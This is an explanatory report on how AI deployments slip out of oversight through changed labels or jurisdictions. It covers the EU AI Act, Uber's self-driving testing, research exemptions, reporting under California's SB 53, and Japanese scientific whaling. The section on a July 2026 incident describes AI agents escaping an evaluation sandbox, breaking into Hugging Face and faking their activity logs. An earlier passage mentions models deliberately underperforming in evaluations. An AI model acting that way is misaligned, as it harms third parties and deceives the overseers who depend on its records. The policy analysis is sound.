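# How AI Deployments Leave Oversight by Changing Their Declared Status or Jurisdiction

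## How can a change of label or location take an AI system out of oversight?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the legal duties of those who build or use AI systems, such as testing, keeping records, reporting accidents or holding a permit, and the officials who enforce those duties. Much of it is new. In a review for the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The most prominent such law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024.

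Each AI oversight law applies only to whatever fits a legal description, such as a system that a company has "placed on the market" or a model above a certain size. The fact or description that makes a rule apply is its trigger. A company can escape a rule by giving up the activity that worried lawmakers, or by continuing it under a different description or in a different place. Relabelling means changing what a company says a system is while the system's function and risk stay much the same. Relocation means moving a company, a server, a training run or a decision to another jurisdiction, much as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience.

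Both routes depend on who decides whether a trigger applies, and the operator usually decides first. It knows how much computing power it used, which customers it has in mind and whether its staff really watch the system. A regulator mostly learns these things from the operator. A system's declared status is its operator's description of it (such as research, human-supervised or low-risk) when that description determines which rules apply. The AI Act leaves much of this classification to firms, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls a loophole.

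The Act contains an example of every main type of trigger.

| Trigger | Example from the EU AI Act | A description that brings lighter duties, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | The Act covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer their outputs from what they receive | Software that only follows rules set by people |
| Use | Education and vocational training are high-risk uses | A general-purpose model that schools, among many others, happen to use |
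| Role | The provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, carries the most duties | The deployer, which uses the system |
| Size | Training compute above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class | A model below that figure |
| Release | Duties follow when a company places a system on the EU market or puts it into service | A system developed and put into service solely for scientific research |
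| Place | The Act reaches a foreign company if people use its system's output in the EU | A system whose output stays outside the EU |

### Avoidance, evasion, avoision and honest gaps

A system that escapes a rule may do so for quite different reasons, and only some of them call for a response.

Avoidance is usually lawful. For example, a company that removes the exam-marking feature from its product because education is a high-risk use avoids the stricter duties, but it also removes the risk that came with the feature, which is generally what lawmakers want.

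Unlawful evasion breaks the rule and usually hides the breach. A developer would evade the Act if it trained a model above the size threshold and reported a lower figure. Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions only during tests, were another form of unlawful evasion. Yew and colleagues compare AI models that deliberately underperform in evaluations to these devices.

Avoision, which lies between avoidance and evasion, is conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Yew and colleagues give the example of seed producers who, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities. Those plants were not legally "genetically modified", so the rules did not apply to them.

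A system can fall outside oversight through an honest gap in the law, without anyone having relabelled or moved it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car, gives an example. When the ride-hailing company Uber tested such cars in Pittsburgh before the crash, Pennsylvania's transport department had not issued guidance on testing them. In June 2019, 21 US states still had no rules on such testing.

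Different evidence helps identify each of these. Training logs, contracts and server records can establish whether a declaration was true, and a knowingly false one points to evasion. If the declaration was true, an investigator would compare the system before and after the change. If the risky function is gone, the company avoided the rule and nobody lost any protection. If function and risk are much the same, a new description that appears just after a new rule or a regulator's letter suggests avoision. So do internal messages or advertisements that describe the system differently from the company's filings. An honest gap produces no such evidence, because the operator's description never changed.

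Even with good records, avoision can be hard to identify. Identifying it depends on knowing the law's purpose, and people who fought over the drafting will often disagree about that. The line between avoision and evasion is also only as clear as the case law. Yew and colleagues point out that courts had yet to interpret the AI Act, so some readings that look arguable may turn out to be plain breaches.

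### The three tiers of avoision under the AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort the possible exits from the Act by how much of it a company would escape.

A company gains most by leaving the Act's scope altogether. Since the definition requires some autonomy, a company might place a person between the model and the outcome and argue that its software only gives advice. Or it might run its models abroad, give their outputs to staff there, and have those staff make decisions that affect people in the EU. It could then argue that only a human decision entered the Union. The drafters foresaw something like this. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, extend it to foreign companies whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", expressly to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues accept this but reply that if a person makes the decision, there is still room to dispute whose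 output it was. They add that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so involving a person may barely reduce the risk.

A company within the Act's scope may still claim an exemption for scientific research or for open-source releases, which others may freely use, modify and pass on. The Act does not define a free and open-source licence in detail, which leaves room for "open-washing", where a company claims the open-source exemption while withholding documentation, restricting access or releasing a model that few others could afford to run. But the open-source exemption for AI systems does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited practices, and the partial exemption for general-purpose models does not cover those in the systemic-risk class.

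The remaining tier consists of moves to a lighter category, which reduce a company's duties without ending them. A company selling to schools could present its product as a general-purpose model with many uses, including education, and so face fewer requirements than the provider of a high-risk education system. A company can also reduce its duties by avoiding the role of provider or passing it on. A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so it has a reason to steer the model with written instructions instead of retraining it, even where the effect would be the same. A provider has a reason to define the system's intended purpose narrowly, since a customer who changes that purpose can become the provider in its place. Yew and colleagues find a precedent in data protection law, where Microsoft argued that schools, as controllers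 of their students' data, were responsible for informing the students about it.

This taxonomy covers conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs contrary to its intent in some way, and makes economic sense, for instance because it costs less than compliance. None of these three criteria concerns the company's intentions. A firm that falls into a gap in the Act without trying to, and profits from it, could come close to meeting all three, so evidence of a changed description matters a great deal in practice.

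Yew and colleagues admit that in 2025 there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act, and they use precedents from other fields to make their hypotheses plausible. Their taxonomy is best read as a list of loopholes in the Act's text, and it doesn't estimate how many companies have used them.

The incentive is easier to document. Yew and colleagues collect estimates that bringing a system into compliance can cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs, though many systems would cost far less. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, a ceiling that the Act reserves for prohibited practices. To avoid both the compliance costs and the fines, a company has a reason to move its system outside the Act's scope rather than openly break the Act.

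### Uber in California and Arizona, 2016 to 2018

One older case, from self-driving cars, involved both a disputed label and a move, and it left an unusually full record.

California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The statute's text on LegiScan defines autonomous technology by its "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator. It excludes driver-assistance features, such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, that cannot drive the car on their own. The permit cost $150, but according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*, a holder also had to post a $5 million insurance policy or bond, report accidents to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and report every time the driver had to take back control.

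Uber and the DMV had been arguing by email since September 2016 over whether Uber's cars fell under this definition. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the company's self-driving project, told the department in an email quoted by Gizmodo that "getting a permit reinforces the misperception that we are an AV". On 14 December, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a permit. Uber advertised "Self-Driving Ubers" in its launch announcement, but said there that the permit rules did not apply because the cars were not yet ready to drive without a person monitoring them.

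In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski defended this position as a matter of principle. He argued that Uber's cars worked the same way as Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit, and that Uber was not trying to exploit a loophole.

The state disagreed at once. Brian Soublet, the DMV's chief counsel, called the service illegal in a letter reproduced in full in Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016). He noted that 20 companies already had approval to test 130 vehicles. Two days later, in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, Neri and Tigno (2016) threatened on behalf of the state's Attorney General to seek an injunction. The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying they were not properly marked as test vehicles, and again invited the company to apply for a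 permit, according to its statement in Business Insider's *Uber caves after DMV gives its self-driving cars the death blow*. Within about a week of the launch, the cars were on flatbed trucks to Arizona, according to KQED's *Uber's Change of Heart*.

The wording of the statute gave Uber's reading some support, since a prototype that needs constant watching is arguably not "capable" of driving without monitoring. But the testing rules required a trained person in the driver's seat, either controlling the car or monitoring it and ready to take over. If the presence of a monitor took a car outside the definition, hardly any test car would have needed a permit, yet 20 companies held one. No court settled the point, because Uber withdrew first. Uber's conduct was avoision at most if its reading was right, and a breach if the DMV's was, though an open one without the concealment that usually goes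 with evasion. In either case, the emails and advertising suggest that this was not an honest gap, because Uber had known the DMV's view for months and advertised the cars to the public under the description it rejected before the DMV.

Uber's move to Arizona is a case of regulatory arbitrage, which means using differences between jurisdictions to do the same thing under lighter requirements. Uber had praised Arizona as "pro technology" in its launch announcement. A 2015 executive order let developers test cars there without applying, with or without a person inside, and required only that someone inside or outside the car could direct it if necessary. A new order of 1 March 2018 required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. The NTSB found that Uber did not file one because its cars always carried an operator. Uber's argument based on the operator's presence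 had been contested in California, but the Arizona requirement clearly did not apply to cars with an operator.

On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of the cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber's design did not allow emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars and had switched off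 Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, so the safeguard that failed was the human monitoring on which Uber had based its case in California. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

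California's permit might not have saved her. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber had given in and obtained one in March 2017, so for a year before the crash it could have tested legally in either state. The NTSB's listed conditions for a California permit include operator training, prior testing under controlled conditions, and reports of crashes and takeovers, but not a second operator. The board also cautioned that no comprehensive study had measured which state rules make testing safer. In its view, Arizona had no step at which an official would have read a company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before the cars went out.

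California rewrote the definition that Uber had contested. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2020), a draft whose forms are dated February 2017, provides that the presence of a monitoring employee in the car "shall not affect" whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. A later version, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, keeps that clause and also covers cars "designed with the goal" of driving themselves, which includes prototypes that cannot yet do so safely. The department may use any relevant information to decide whether a car qualifies, including the manufacturer's own demonstrations and media reports, so under this rule Uber's launch announcement could have served as evidence against the company. This is a substance test, which classifies a system by what it does, whatever its operator calls it.

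After the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and the company let its California permit lapse. The California DMV told Uber that any new application would have to address the findings from the Tempe crash, according to CBS News' *Uber loses self-driving test permit in California*. Arizona had not changed its testing rules by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, and other developers could still test there on the same terms Uber had.

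## What happens when a system is called research, internal or experimental?

California's rewritten rules require a company to get a permit before testing a self-driving car on a public road, even if the car is an early prototype. Most duties under the EU AI Act, by contrast, begin only when a system reaches the market or goes into use, and they may never apply to a system built purely for scientific research.

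### The AI Act's two research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models that their makers built and put into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exemption also covers a system's output. It has no time limit, so a model that a university builds to predict the shapes of proteins and uses for nothing else can stay exempt indefinitely. If a hospital starts using the same model to choose treatments, research is no longer its sole purpose and the exemption ends. A general-purpose chatbot does not become exempt when a laboratory uses it to summarise papers, because nobody developed it specifically for research. Under Recital 25, as published on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, such systems remain covered by the Act.

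Article 2(8) exempts the activity of researching, testing and developing a system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the purpose is wholly commercial. Recital 25, in the text given by Mishcon de Reya, includes "product-oriented" research. Once either event happens, the system has to comply like any other. The exemption never covers "testing in real world conditions", so a company that tries out an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants can't rely on it, even if it calls the trial an experiment.

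Commercial research can benefit from both exemptions, but Article 2(8) is the more secure one. Before releasing a system, a company can rely on Article 2(8) without arguing that its work is scientific. Once the system is in use, the company can rely only on Article 2(6), which, as Yew and colleagues note, does not clearly exclude commercial research and development. Article 2(6)'s "sole purpose" condition is demanding, but a company that isn't planning a product might meet it.

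Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it before or without public release, is harder to classify. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Under that wording, a bank that builds a system to screen job applicants and uses it in its Frankfurt office has put the system into service, even without selling it. An AI company whose European staff use an unreleased system every day to write code seems to have done the same, unless that use is solely scientific, which it probably isn't if the code goes into the company's products.

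This reading has two difficulties. First, the definition concerns AI systems, whereas the duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97 also lifts those duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Second, officials have sometimes described the exemption more broadly than the text does. The European Commission's public summary of the Act treats research, development and prototyping as exempt until a system is "released on the market", and leaves out the words about putting a system into service. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that interested parties have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and product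 development.

### The arguments for and against

The drafters wanted the Act to "respect freedom of science" and to avoid undermining research. A university group may build dozens of models to test one idea and never use most of them again. Documenting each to the standard of a commercial product would be expensive and protect almost nobody. Regulating earlier would also be difficult in practice, because the Act classifies many systems by their intended use and a prototype may not have one yet.

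Yew and colleagues fear that companies will present ordinary commercial work as research. Some of the scholars they cite argue that the research exemption carries an ethical obligation to publish the results, but the Act doesn't require this, so a company can keep its findings secret and remain exempt. It could also use the exempt period to acquire patents and hire scarce researchers, then release a product once its rivals have fallen behind. These concerns are mostly about competition. The public loses little protection, because the exemption ends and the Act applies in full when the company launches the product.

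Research that reaches the public without a launch is more of a problem for oversight. In AI companies, the same team often does both research and product work, and Yew and colleagues report that datasets meant only for research are sometimes used commercially. Some companies do this deliberately, a practice known as "data laundering". In other cases, a large organisation loses track of where its data came from.

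The AI Act's exemptions do little to prevent either. They end at points defined for systems and models, not datasets, so a research team can hand its data to a product team without creating any new duty. The finished product has to comply when it is released, but by then anyone tracing the data's origin depends on the company's own records. Yew and colleagues call it "willful blindness" when a firm moves work into research knowing that some of the results will probably end up in its products. This would be hard to prove, because a firm that preferred not to know would leave much the same records as a disorganised one.

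The argument that rules are unnecessary before there is a product depends on the assumption that a system under development can't do much harm to outsiders. That was reasonable when a model under test could only produce text for its developers to read. The assumption is weaker for AI agents, which can take actions on computer networks.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

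The models differed in legal status. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more powerful unreleased model.

The work's internal status affected OpenAI's own precautions as well as its legal duties. The company ran the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products. According to an OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. The most capable model therefore had fewer restrictions than the models available to the public.

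John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, defended part of this at a California Assembly hearing on 10 August. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said the conditions were not representative of normal deployment and that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". He has a point about the filters, since a test of hacking ability is of little use if they stop the model from hacking. But that doesn't explain the weak monitoring, which OpenAI could presumably have strengthened without invalidating the test.

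There were signs of trouble before July. According to OpenAI's technical report, as described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

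The public learned of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the models had not broken out of anything, because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. She said Anthropic had halted the testing and notified the organisations, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

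Meta disclosed a similar incident. But Mission Local reported that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Because the companies decide what to disclose, nobody outside them can say how often this happens.

OpenAI does not seem to have relabelled anything, since the work was an internal evaluation and the company described it as one. If the law failed to cover it, the evidence points to a genuine gap in the law rather than avoision. The industry did help create that gap, however. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied in 2025 against the California law that might have applied. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, wrote in a post quoted by Booth that the version the legislature passed would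 have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed.

### Which part of California's definition was not met?

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LexBlog. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

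SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four categories, none of which is limited to models that a company has released. Calling a model "internal" therefore does not by itself take an incident outside the statute.

| Category of critical safety incident | Did the July 2026 incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No, nobody was reported hurt |
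| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No, the damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, although OpenAI arguably lost control |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

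Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", but he did not say which element was missing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, thought the obstacle was the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but those are part of the definition of catastrophic risk. For loss of control, a single bodily injury would have been enough, and there was none. In a statement to Mission Local, Cal OES added only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

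Three of the categories do not apply because nobody was injured and the damage was not very large. The incident was therefore reportable only if it met the several conditions of the deception category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as is known, did not plan for an attack on a real company.

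Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI. In July, they wrote that the models might just have used every available means to complete the task, and no public evidence at the time showed whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before METR's findings came out.

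Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining requirement, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk a little, and that an incident with limited losses and no injuries is far from mass casualties. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez lists serious autonomous cyberattacks and the evasion of human control among the catastrophic scenarios that the law covers, and the July incident involved both on a small scale. The definition also gives no baseline for judging an increase. If Cal OES was right that the incident fell short, it most likely failed this requirement, but that is an inference from the text, and the state has not confirmed it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the incident.

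Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer has to settle these questions before it knows whether it must report. Deciding whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous takes the kind of information that a report is supposed to produce. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure, and would let regulators adjust the list over time. This rule might well have covered the warning signs of May and June. It would also produce more reports of minor events, so they would keep most reports simple and let companies combine them.

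Even when an incident must be reported, the state may learn little from the report. Arnold and Llerena point out that current laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have obtained. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer would face the same doubts there.

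SB 53 also does not require developers to report incidents involving models outside the frontier class, as LexBlog notes. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was "non frontier", and she asked whether the law's threshold should be lower. If she was using the term as the law does, Anthropic would have had no duty to report that model's part in the incident even if someone had been hurt.

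### Reporting in the European Union

OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The difference appears to depend on whether a model has been released. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the market, but not the other model, which according to Constantin did most of the work. Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover that second model.

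If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 2(8) exempted the whole evaluation as testing before release. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions might not have applied, because OpenAI had set up a closed environment and did not intend the models to leave it. If OpenAI later released the model, the Act would apply from then on, possibly months after the incident. On this reading, a regulator's right to be told about the same break-in would depend on whether a released model took part.

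The gap is likely to matter more over time. Arnold and Llerena expect the models companies use internally to be generally more capable than those they sell, and think the difference may grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. A reporting duty that begins at release would then not cover the most capable models for longer periods.

The July incident probably fell outside California's law because the harm was too small, and dropping the label "internal" would not change that. A similar incident in Europe might fall outside the law there because the model was unreleased, which lowering the harm threshold would not fix.

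### SB 53's duty to report on internal use

SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of their own frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing, according to the text quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The duty applies even without a release or an accident, so it is broader than anything the AI Act clearly requires for unreleased models.

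SB 53's duty to send summaries covers "any" assessments a developer has made, but it sets no minimum for how many the developer makes or how thorough they are. Arnold and Llerena warn that a rule of this kind, without minimum requirements, gives a company a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. Large developers in California have less reason to do this, because SB 53 also makes them publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company that promised regular assessments and then stopped would leave evidence of the change.

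The summaries are also confidential. Cal OES has set up a secure portal for them and for incident reports, so officials may learn about risks that the public never hears of. There are decent reasons for this, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and would reveal trade secrets. But outsiders can't easily check whether the duty is working. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports, he said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and gave no number.

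Neither this duty nor the duty on incidents requires a company to contain its models. Booth reported in July that no law governed the security of internal deployments. SB 53 is a transparency law, and a developer can comply with its reporting duties while running a poorly secured test.

### OpenAI's request and the legislature's response

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by having it cover frontier models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These duties would go beyond reporting and would apply at the stage that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts.

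OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face would very probably qualify, since the definition doesn't require an injury or a billion dollars in damage. A model that escaped its test environment but stayed within OpenAI's own network might not qualify, nor might one that deceived its developer without touching anyone else's systems. Under this definition, the events of late May could have gone unreported unless the models' internet access already counted as a threat to a third party.

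Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect the company's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI said that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a smaller company might find harder to bear. This is a fair objection about who should have to comply, but it does not show that monitoring models under test is a bad idea. A revenue threshold, like the $500 million one that SB 53 already uses for its heavier duties, would partly answer it.

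Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Legislators proposed such updates on 7 December 2026. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a blogger who supports both of the main bills, describes as building on SB 53. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a proposal to place independent auditors inside the leading companies. A separate bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

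SB 27, introduced by Senator Josh Becker, deals most directly with internal use. According to Mowshowitz, it would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for their own AI research. The bill would therefore restrict the use of a model for research inside the company even if the company never released it.

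## How has the research label fared in whaling, medicine and patents?

Research exemptions are much older than AI law. The main whaling treaty, signed in 1946, contains one, and American judges were discussing an experimental-use defence to patent claims in 1813. Sellers of unapproved drugs rely on a similar idea when they label their products "for research use only". In all three fields, courts or regulators have had to decide whether to believe operators who call their work research.

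### Japan's Antarctic whaling programme

Article VIII of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and the conditions as it "thinks fit", and this whaling is exempt from the rest of the treaty, according to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The article also requires permit holders to process the carcasses where practicable, so they may sell the meat.

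In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits under the treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. It took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began a research programme, JARPA, that killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 years. A study group commissioned by the Japanese government had recommended scientific whaling in 1984 "in order to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean". Japan replied that its critics had taken such statements out of context, and that it made sense to start collecting data at once because the IWC had justified the moratorium by a lack of data on whale stocks. The timing suggests avoision, but it also fits Japan's explanation.

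A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Its main stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and to model how whale species compete for food. The full judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* compares the programme's targets with its catches.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
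| Fin whale | 50, after two trial years with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after two trial years with a target of zero | None |

Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire aboard its factory ship. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair, and the ship could not haul larger whales aboard. Australia argued that the minke catch followed demand for the meat. The court thought no single reason explained the gap.

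### The court's reasoning in 2014

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010, arguing that Japan's JARPA II whaling program was commercial whaling under the guise of science. The court first held that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

The court then considered the two parts of the treaty's phrase separately. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, because scientific staff were systematically collecting and analysing data. Australia had proposed four criteria for genuine science, including peer review and achievable objectives, but the court declined to adopt them or write its own definition.

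The case therefore depended on whether the killing was "for purposes of" the research. The court asked whether Japan had designed and run the programme in a way that was "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". Under this test, the judges assessed the programme against Japan's own aims and did not have to rule on whether those aims were worthwhile.

The court required the research objectives alone to justify the number of whales killed. It observed that governments often pursue several goals at once, so an official's wish to keep the whaling fleet in work would not disqualify a programme, and neither would selling the meat to pay for the research. But if the research required 300 whales and 850 had to be sold to fund it, the permit could not cover the other 550.

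The court ruled against JARPA II mainly because of its sample sizes. The minke target was about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes had much the same subjects and methods. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the IWC's Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA, so 63 of the committee's participants declined to assess the new plan. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to yield the information the plan called for. Japan calculated the minke sample over six years instead of the twelve it used for the other species, and a shorter period generally requires more whales. It gave the court inconsistent reasons for choosing six years, and its own expert witness called the choice "arbitrary".

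The low catches made the target harder to defend. Japan said it could still get useful results from fewer whales, which raised the question of why it needed 850. It also never revised its plan to model competition among the three species, even though it had caught no humpbacks.

The court accepted that researchers cannot examine a whale's stomach contents without killing it. But it found no evidence that Japan had studied whether biopsies, satellite tags or sighting surveys could replace some of the killing. A paper Japan submitted to the Scientific Committee in 2007 called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

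The scientific output was also small. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. The papers used data from nine whales in total and did not address the programme's objectives. The court acknowledged that the main results might come later, but the first six-year phase had already ended.

By twelve votes to four, the court ruled that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also held that the treaty's bans cover all whaling except research under Article VIII and aboriginal subsistence hunting. Because JARPA II fit neither exception, the bans applied, and the court did not need to decide whether the program was commercial.

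Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought the court should have presumed Japan's good faith and made Australia disprove it with "hard conclusive evidence". He also argued that judges cannot assess a research design without doing science themselves. He had a point, since real projects often miss their targets and the majority did examine technical matters such as sampling periods. But requiring proof of bad faith would have brought back the question of motive, on which the evidence is usually ambiguous. Japan was also best placed to explain its figures, and it mostly failed to.

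### Japan's new programme and its withdrawal

Japan soon planned another programme, NEWREP-A, which would kill 333 minke whales a year from 2015 to 2027, about a third of the earlier target, according to the blog No Right Turn (2015). The smaller sample and the end date answered two of the court's criticisms, but an expert panel quoted in Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* found that the proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling". Japan went ahead even though the IWC's Scientific Committee, according to the Irish government's news service, MerrionStreet, also could not confirm that Japan had justified lethal sampling.

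Australia could not easily repeat its lawsuit, because the Government of Japan (2015) had issued a declaration on 6 October 2015 that excluded from the court's jurisdiction any dispute about research on, or exploitation of, "living resources of the sea". ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) interpreted this as an attempt to block future challenges. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs justified the declaration by pointing to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own dispute procedures. The IWC decided that governments would need its approval for research permits, but it had no power to enforce the decision, as The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* reported.

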